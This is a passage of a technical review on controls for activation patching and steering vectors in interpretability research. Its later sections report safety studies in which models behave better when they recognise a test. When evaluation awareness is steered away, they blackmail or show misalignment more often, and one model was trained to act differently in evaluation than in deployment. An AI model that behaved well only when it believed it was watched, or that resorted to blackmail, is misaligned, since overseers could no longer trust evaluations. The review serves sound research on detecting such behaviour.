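The results don't conflict with the Pythia name swap either. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the name where the heads read it and counted shifts in logits. Quirke moved up to five heads against an explicit instruction and required the answer to change, which is a much harder test.

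### When patching creates the effect

A successful transfer can mislead too, because an intervention may force an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The risk is greatest when researchers train the intervention to produce the answer they want. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a direction so that patching along it produces the donor's answer. If a and b are the donor's and the original activation, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

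b + (v · (a − b)) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second value plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

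Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally, with 7 as the donor's input and 3 as the original, changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, which is the donor's answer, even though the patch does not change the unit that normally carries the number. The difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

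Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears once. They patched information about the order of the names, using the feed-forward neurons in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little. On their scale, 0% means the patch has no effect, and 100% means it removes all of the model's average preference for the right name.

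| What they patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the feed-forward layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer, trained with DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after the layer | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream, trained with DAS | 140.7% |

Patching along the trained direction in the feed-forward layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer. Removing the direction's disconnected part cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, though it should have made no difference if that part were irrelevant. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, so training has many to use in such combinations.

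Alternatively, the layer could contain two real pathways that normally cancel, and patching along one direction would reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network supports part of the objection, because rotating its coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the number. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations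 from different components, so the distinction is less arbitrary there.

### Training a direction on meaningless answers

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much of an intervention's success comes from its flexibility. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks built from pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The researchers use a method to choose a direction, then patch along it to try to change one continuation into the other.

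In the control tasks, they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" but kept the division into singular and plural. The model has no reason to continue a singular subject with "dog", so an intervention that succeeds here must have created the link itself. They define selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. For Pythia 6.9B the averages were:

| Method for choosing the direction | Shift in log odds on the real tasks | Selectivity |
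|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear classifier | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had almost three times the effect of the classifier's direction but lower selectivity. At least three-quarters of its effect also appeared with the meaningless answers. The other methods never use the model's output to choose a direction, so they cannot learn a link to "dog". A comparison with random directions would not have revealed the problem, since DAS far outperforms them.

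DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model, so the size of a trained direction's effect is a poor measure of how much the model uses that direction. The directions DAS finds still aren't worthless, because a selectivity of 2.48 is well above zero.

The problem gets worse if the intervention can use any function rather than a single direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, patches produced the predicted answers almost perfectly even in networks with random weights. The mappings also worked on unseen test data, so held-out evaluation doesn't solve the problem. The paper suggests restricting the mapping to linear functions if there is reason to think the network represents the information linearly.

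*Whose Effect Is It?* responds to this debate by taking the effect of copying the donor's whole state at the same place as a reference. Copying involves no training, so it can't learn a new link. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 case, where one direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer had an effect of −8%, the remaining dimensions would have to contribute about −55 points if the approximation held exactly.

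On CausalGym, the paper finds that the median effect of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Training DAS to match the effect of the real change in input instead removed most of the excess, so most of the excess came from the objective rather than the network.

Using the effect of copying the whole state as a reference makes suspicious cases easy to spot, but it can be too strict. If two real pathways cancel each other out, copying the whole state shows no effect, and the effect of an intervention that correctly isolates one pathway will look inflated.

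Copying without training can also mislead, because changing only some positions can create a combination that no real prompt produces. In Pythia 410M, copying the whole state at just the adjective and the verb of a film review had about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input. The name swap has the same weakness, since the selected heads receive one name while the rest of the model still receives the other. But its replacement vectors come from a real prompt and were not trained to make a particular name more likely, so the gain for the substituted name is much harder to dismiss than an equal gain from DAS.

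## Steering directions against random and unrelated directions

The matched controls for a steering vector are other directions. The usual one, a random direction of the same length, is easy to beat because it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Other controls share more with the steering vector:

| Control direction | What it shares with the steering vector | What could still explain the vector's larger effect |
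|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | Length | The vector disturbs the model more per unit of length |
| Random, scaled to disturb unrelated text equally | Overall disturbance | The vector resembles real activations |
| Same recipe, shuffled labels | Prompts, recipe and length | The two groups of texts differ in something besides the concept |
| Same recipe, unrelated concept | Being a consistent contrast between real texts | The concept, or something closely linked to it |

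Researchers usually build steering vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA). They collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as the same question with a flattering answer and with a frank one, then subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences. For a shuffled-label control, they swap the two texts in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, before averaging. For an unrelated-concept control, they use pairs that differ in something else, such as whether a book is on the top or bottom shelf.

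A vector for an unrelated concept is usually the hardest control to outperform. The model represents the contrast used to build the vector, so later layers are likely to respond to it, and the differences within the pairs add up instead of cancelling. The vector may also change something that many behaviours depend on, such as how formal or fictional the text seems. Zhou's happiness direction, the control for a fear direction, was of this kind. If a vector for shelf positions changes a model's honesty as much as a vector for honesty does, the honesty vector's effect is poor evidence that its meaning matters.

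### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match their controls on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. They measure it on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. For a small push of c times the direction v,

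KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

change in the behaviour score ≈ c (g · v)

Here g is the gradient of the behaviour score, and F, the Fisher information, measures how quickly the output probabilities change as the activation moves. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 0.04 for a random direction of the same length. The random direction then needs a multiplier ten times the steering vector's to disturb neutral text equally. To first order, this larger multiplier also increases the random direction's effect on the behaviour tenfold.

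Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less likely to agree with users just to please them. Across 128 questions, the vector moved the difference between the logits of two possible answers by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all scaled to nearly the same KL divergence. One kind was a random mixture of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.

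| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above the steering vector | Adjusted p | Cosine with the vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random mixture of eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The random directions were almost perpendicular to the steering vector: their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014. Yet one in twenty had an effect of at least 2.35, more than half the steering vector's effect. This is probably in large part because the random directions had to be scaled up more to match the disturbance the steering vector caused. The steering vector could have looked far more exceptional if all the directions had been compared at equal length.

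The steering vector passed the first two comparisons but narrowly failed the third. It had a larger effect than 316 of the 320 shuffled vectors, which was not enough to meet the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to work on nearly every question, which they tested with the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects. This was −1.5, so the vector moved at least seven questions the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The reported p-values imply that about 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well on this measure. A vector can therefore have an unusually large average effect and still do worse than most random directions on the questions it harms. Luo and colleagues did not establish how reliably this second test detects a vector that works, so they treat the failure as inconclusive rather than as evidence against the vector.

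### Shuffled labels can leave the concept in place

The four shuffled vectors with larger effects than the steering vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of the vector they were meant to test.

In an extreme case, the difference between the two texts is the same vector d in every pair. Shuffling the labels gives some pairs a difference of d and others −d. With 100 pairs, a shuffle might leave 54 of one and 46 of the other, so the average is 0.08d. Scaling this up to the steering vector's length gives d again. Apart from rare exact ties, every shuffled vector becomes either d or −d. About half of the controls are therefore identical to the steering vector, so its p-value is at least about 0.5 even if its effect is real.

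Real pairs are less consistent, but the same thing happens to a smaller degree. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference with length 1, and rms is the root mean square. A is 1 when all the differences lie along one line. It was 0.61 for the sycophancy vector, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't make the shuffled vectors more independent of the target. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

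A shuffled-label comparison still gives a valid p-value for whether the labels matter, provided the two texts in each pair would be interchangeable if the concept had no effect. But the comparison is hardest to pass when the pairs express the concept most consistently, which is when it should be easiest. A failure is therefore weak evidence of generic disruption, particularly when the controls with the largest effects are also the most aligned with the target. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines, which can both be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

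Swapping exactly half of the pairs is a better way to shuffle. In the extreme case, the differences would then cancel completely and leave nothing to scale up. Luo and colleagues used a version of this in a later study, swapping eight pairs in every block of 16, though they caution that their alignment measurements do not carry over to it. A vector for continuing English text in French passed all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while a vector for less toxic language passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

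These results show that a steering vector can pass even the demanding version of the comparison. But all three passes assume that either text in a pair was equally likely to get either label, and none would hold if the odds could be even slightly uneven, at 1.1 to 1.

### Seven behaviours in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran a broader comparison on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj built CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. For each one, Raj chose a layer and then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than a set amount. This produced 109 settings. On held-out questions, steering moved the probability of the answer showing the behaviour an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction.

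At each setting, Raj drew 20 random directions with the same length as the learned direction, 20 with the same KL divergence on prompts about the other behaviours, and 20 from shuffled labels. Each kind of control had an average effect below half a percentage point. Raj presents the difference as evidence that the effects depend on the learned directions.

These averages would be near zero even if the controls had large effects. Every random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, and so is every pattern of shuffled labels. To first order, opposite directions have opposite effects, which cancel in the average. The spread of the controls is what matters, and Raj also reports how often the steering vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile:

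| Model | Settings | Random, same length | Random, same KL divergence | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All | 109 | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest control values, so a vector no better than its controls would exceed it 5% to 10% of the time. All the figures are far above that, but they fall as the controls get harder. In Llama 3.1, almost half of the settings did not clearly stand out from the shuffled-label vectors. This doesn't mean that almost half of the effects were generic, because some of the shuffled-label vectors were probably close to the target, as in the sycophancy test on Qwen3-14B.

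The procedure also favours the steering vectors because Raj chose the layer and strength that suited each vector, then tested its controls at the same layer. The same-length and shuffled-label controls also used the same strength as the vector, while Raj set the strength of the other controls by their KL divergence. If a control would have worked well two layers later, the test would not detect this. Repeating the whole search for each control would remove the advantage, just as rerunning a selector on shuffled answers removes it for a set of heads.

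Raj did not use unrelated concepts as controls at these settings, but a separate experiment suggests what effect they might have. Raj added the vector for one behaviour and measured each of the other six, at seven depths in each model. The other behaviours moved up or down by an average of 3.6 points at about 42% of the way through the model, and by an average of 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths.

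The depth with the largest side effects is also close to where steering worked best in three of the four models. The 3.6 points are more than a quarter of the 12.4 points for the intended behaviours, but the comparison is rough because Raj used different strengths in the two experiments. Some of the behaviours are also related, such as accepting correction and wanting to keep running, which are near opposites. Still, a vector for another behaviour looks like a considerably stricter control than a random direction, whose first-order effect would be tiny.

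A related test measures how steering affects two rival concepts. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scores every response on how far it applies each of two ethical frameworks, and reports that the vectors for them are interchangeable. If a vector for weighing consequences also makes a model talk more about duties, it may be changing how much the model moralises rather than which theory it follows. Measuring only the intended framework would miss this, and so would a comparison with random directions.

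### The answer's position or its meaning

Multiple-choice questions add another way for a vector to succeed without carrying the concept. Suppose the sycophantic answer is always option A in the pairs used to build the vector. The difference within each pair then reflects both sycophancy and the letter A, and a vector that only favours A would pass a test with the same layout. Comparing the vector with ones built from shuffled labels would not reveal this. Shuffling breaks the link to both the letter and sycophancy, so the original vector would still have a larger effect.

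One remedy is to swap the options in the test questions and check whether the effect follows the meaning or the letter. Raj scored answers by meaning, regardless of letter. If the letters are balanced, a vector that only favours A gains on half the questions and loses on the other half.

Another remedy is to remove the options. Raj had the models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and another model scored them from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones were steered. The averages across the four models were:

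| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Pushing in either direction made the models hallucinate slightly more and refuse slightly less. A first-order effect changes sign when the push does, so a change in the same direction both times suggests a second-order effect, which generic disruption would produce. The changes for hallucination and the increase-refusal condition are small and could also be noise. The free-text experiment did not include random directions, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

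Reversing a vector is a useful check, but passing it doesn't establish that the concept matters. In Qwen3-14B, the sycophancy vector had an effect of 4.23 and its negative had an effect of −3.90. This rules out disruption that shifts the result the same way regardless of the vector's sign. However, to first order, reversing any direction that isn't perpendicular to the gradient reverses its effect, even if the direction is random.

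The effect can also have the wrong sign. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), directions that separate a concept very well can steer behaviour the opposite way. Similarly, Dahiya and Blondin's classifier direction lowered accuracy when it should have raised it. A large difference from the controls is therefore not enough if nobody predicted its sign.

### Injected concepts against injected noise

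In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether a model can tell that someone has altered its activations. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards one of nine concepts, such as cats, death or programming, while it processed the first part of a conversation. Then they stopped steering and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from stored activations.

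Steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question, and from 0.8% to 39.9% after the model had read a document explaining how it might access its earlier states.

The noise control replaced each concept vector with a random direction of the same length. Across 16 prompt wordings, nine concepts and ten repetitions, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. The exception was a vaguely worded question preceded by a poetic text about attention, where noise raised it by 10.9 points, about a quarter of the 45.1-point increase produced by the concepts.

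An average of 0.24 points could come from larger effects that cancel out, as they did in Raj's controls. Where the model almost never says "yes" without steering, the probability of "yes" can hardly fall, so a near-zero average means that nearly all the random directions had little effect. In other conditions the probability could move both ways. For example, it was 47% before steering with the poetic document and a more explicit question. The spread of effects across individual random directions would therefore be more informative than their average.

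Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to "interpretable concept directions". Matching noise to the concept vectors only by length is a weak control, and noise with an equal KL divergence would have tested this conclusion better. Vectors computed from shuffled labels would also help to distinguish the effect of a meaningful concept from that of any direction built from real activations.

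Other concepts are suitable controls for a second question, which asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, so each concept serves as a control for the other eight. They are unsuitable for the yes-or-no question, because a model that detects injected thoughts should detect them too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues shuffled the list on each trial and read the answer from layer 62 of 64, where the signal was clearest.

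With the explanatory document, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept it was, out of a possible 3.17. Random noise could not produce this, since it contains no information about the concept. But the successes were uneven:

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average across all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
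| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model often chose programming or truth whatever the injected concept was, so the high scores for those two are weaker evidence of identification than they seem. The result for love is better evidence, because the model chose love about eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average. The answers for death and bread show no sign of identification in this condition.

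Answers to unrelated questions also make the first result harder to interpret. Steering barely changed answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, but it changed answers about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, answers about misconceptions changed more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. Steering may therefore make the model more likely to say "yes" when the answer is uncertain, which could account for part of the 21.1 points.

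### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Controls for steering matter most when researchers use steering in safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test understates the risk. To correct for this, researchers subtract a direction associated with being tested and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, its awareness of the test may have been holding it back, or the steering may have disrupted it in some other way. The second explanation is a serious possibility because researchers have reported that even random directions can weaken safe behaviour.

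*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both sparse-autoencoder features related to testing and vectors from contrasting sentences, after which the model mentioned being tested less often. A learned feature needs the same controls as any other direction, including comparison with features for unrelated concepts. Another useful control is an autoencoder with some of its weights fixed at random values. If its features steered the model as well as the trained features did, the trained features' success would be poor evidence that training had found the model's own concepts.

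Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's system card, its report on the model's capabilities and safety. According to a passage from the card quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, subtracting one vector, "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits and made the model say less often that it was being tested. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The random controls had "substantially smaller effects" on both measures.

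The other awareness vectors also had much smaller effects. This partly makes up for the weakness of random controls, because if any contrast between real texts could increase misbehaviour, those vectors should have done so too. But it weakens the claim that awareness restrains the model, since several vectors meant to suppress awareness had little effect on behaviour. Those vectors also had little effect on the model's statements about being tested, so they may have failed to suppress awareness.

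If a researcher tries five awareness vectors and reports the largest effect, the control should be the largest effect among five random directions, not their average. Otherwise, some of the difference comes from picking the best of five vectors.

In a separate check reported in the card, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. Steering with the successful vector lowered the estimated rate substantially but left it fairly high. A commenter in Ivanov's thread points out that the oracle might infer from other information in the activations, such as the fictional company, that the scenario is a test. If so, the remaining rate would overstate how often the model itself recognised the test.

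Anthropic has continued to use the method, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section of the same name. Whether the method's random controls are sufficient therefore matters for more than one model.

### A vector for bookshelves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replicated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the institute's post, describes the design and reports a much less reassuring result.

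The institute's researchers reportedly steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and checked that the model could still do mathematics and call software functions. Besides the vectors for being tested, they used vectors from contrasts unrelated to testing. One came from contrasting a sentence about placing a book on the bottom shelf with the same sentence about the top shelf. According to Smith, this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the vectors for being tested.

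Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often wrote that it was in a test. Smith takes these opposite effects as proof of more than generic noise. But as with the reversed sycophancy vector, opposite effects are evidence only against disruption that always shifts behavior in the same direction, and they don't show that shelves have anything to do with blackmail.

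The summary gives no blackmail rates, numbers of runs or confidence intervals, so "comparable" could still mean a considerable difference. It is also second-hand, so its details deserve less confidence than a published experiment's. The general result is plausible because a contrast between two real sentences is a much stronger control than a random direction.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic reported that random controls had small effects on Claude Opus 4.6, while the institute reportedly found that steering with unrelated concepts had large effects on GLM-5. Both can be true even of the same model, since random directions hardly affect most outputs. The results would conflict directly only if Anthropic's random controls had come from contrasting sentences, as the institute's directions did. Anthropic's results for its other awareness vectors come closest to a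 direct conflict, because those vectors did come from real contrasts and had small effects.

The tests also differed, in that Anthropic's audits measured misaligned behaviour in general, while the institute used a single scenario. If GLM-5 was close to the threshold between blackmailing and not, many different vectors might supply the modest push needed to change its behaviour. Averages over many scenarios would be less sensitive to one borderline case. Applying a vector at every layer could also magnify small differences between directions.

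The GLM-5 result undermines one inference from the Opus 4.6 experiment. If a vector about bookshelves could also have had a larger effect than random directions, a larger effect can't show that a vector works by suppressing awareness. Reduced awareness may still explain the misbehaviour that steering produced in Claude Opus 4.6. According to Smith, the institute's researchers think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing, but want more evidence.

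The bookshelf vector might even support that view. It changed both how often GLM-5 said it was being tested and how often it chose blackmail, so it may overlap with the direction for being tested. A first check would be the cosine between the two vectors, as it was for the shuffled sycophancy vectors. If the cosine is high, the bookshelf vector is a poor control. If it is near zero, the vector probably affects blackmail in some other way, or affects the model's awareness of being tested indirectly in later layers.

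Other results are harder to explain by test awareness alone. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. One vector reportedly made GLM-5 less likely to mention being tested, and also less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention the test. If the vector had worked only by making the model less aware of the test, misbehaviour should have increased.

Steering might also change behaviour because the model notices it. A commenter in Ivanov's thread raises this concern about vectors that suppress awareness. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that injecting concepts could make Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more likely to report an intervention, while injecting noise usually could not. If something similar happens in safety tests, steering with unrelated concepts would control for this side effect better than steering with random directions. However,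 Qwen's answer hardly changed when it was asked the plain question, and there is no evidence yet that noticing an injection alters a model's decision about blackmail.

Another commenter in the thread suggests choosing controls that reduce the model's performance by the same amount as the awareness vector. This is close to matching on KL divergence, and it would address the worry that steering causes misbehaviour by making the model less capable. It would not address the problem of the bookshelf vector, which could reduce performance by the same amount and still change the blackmail rate.

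An informal experiment shows that splitting a contrast into narrower vectors can reveal more than comparing it with noise. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts contrasting evaluation by an automated grader with evaluation by a human. A commenter repeated the test with trait scores, one Gaussian noise vector, and two narrower vectors labelled "evaluator-only" and "criterion-only". The original vector raised the power-seeking score from 19 to 33, and noise raised it to 24. The evaluator-only vector raised it to 42, while the criterion-only vector lowered it to 13.

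The comparison with noise suggests only that the original vector had an unusual effect, and one random draw is weak evidence even for that. The opposite effects of the two narrower vectors suggest which part of the contrast mattered. The commenter describes the work as rushed, so the numbers are best treated as a demonstration of the method.

In all these experiments, nobody knows how the model would behave if it really believed it was in use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently when tested. The model learned to add type hints (optional notes about the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code during evaluation but not during deployment. A steering vector then made it act as if it were deployed even during evaluation. Because the researchers had trained the model to show this difference,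 they knew which change to look for. If a bookshelf vector, tested in the same model, also removed the type hints, that would be strong evidence that the method does not depend on the vector's meaning.
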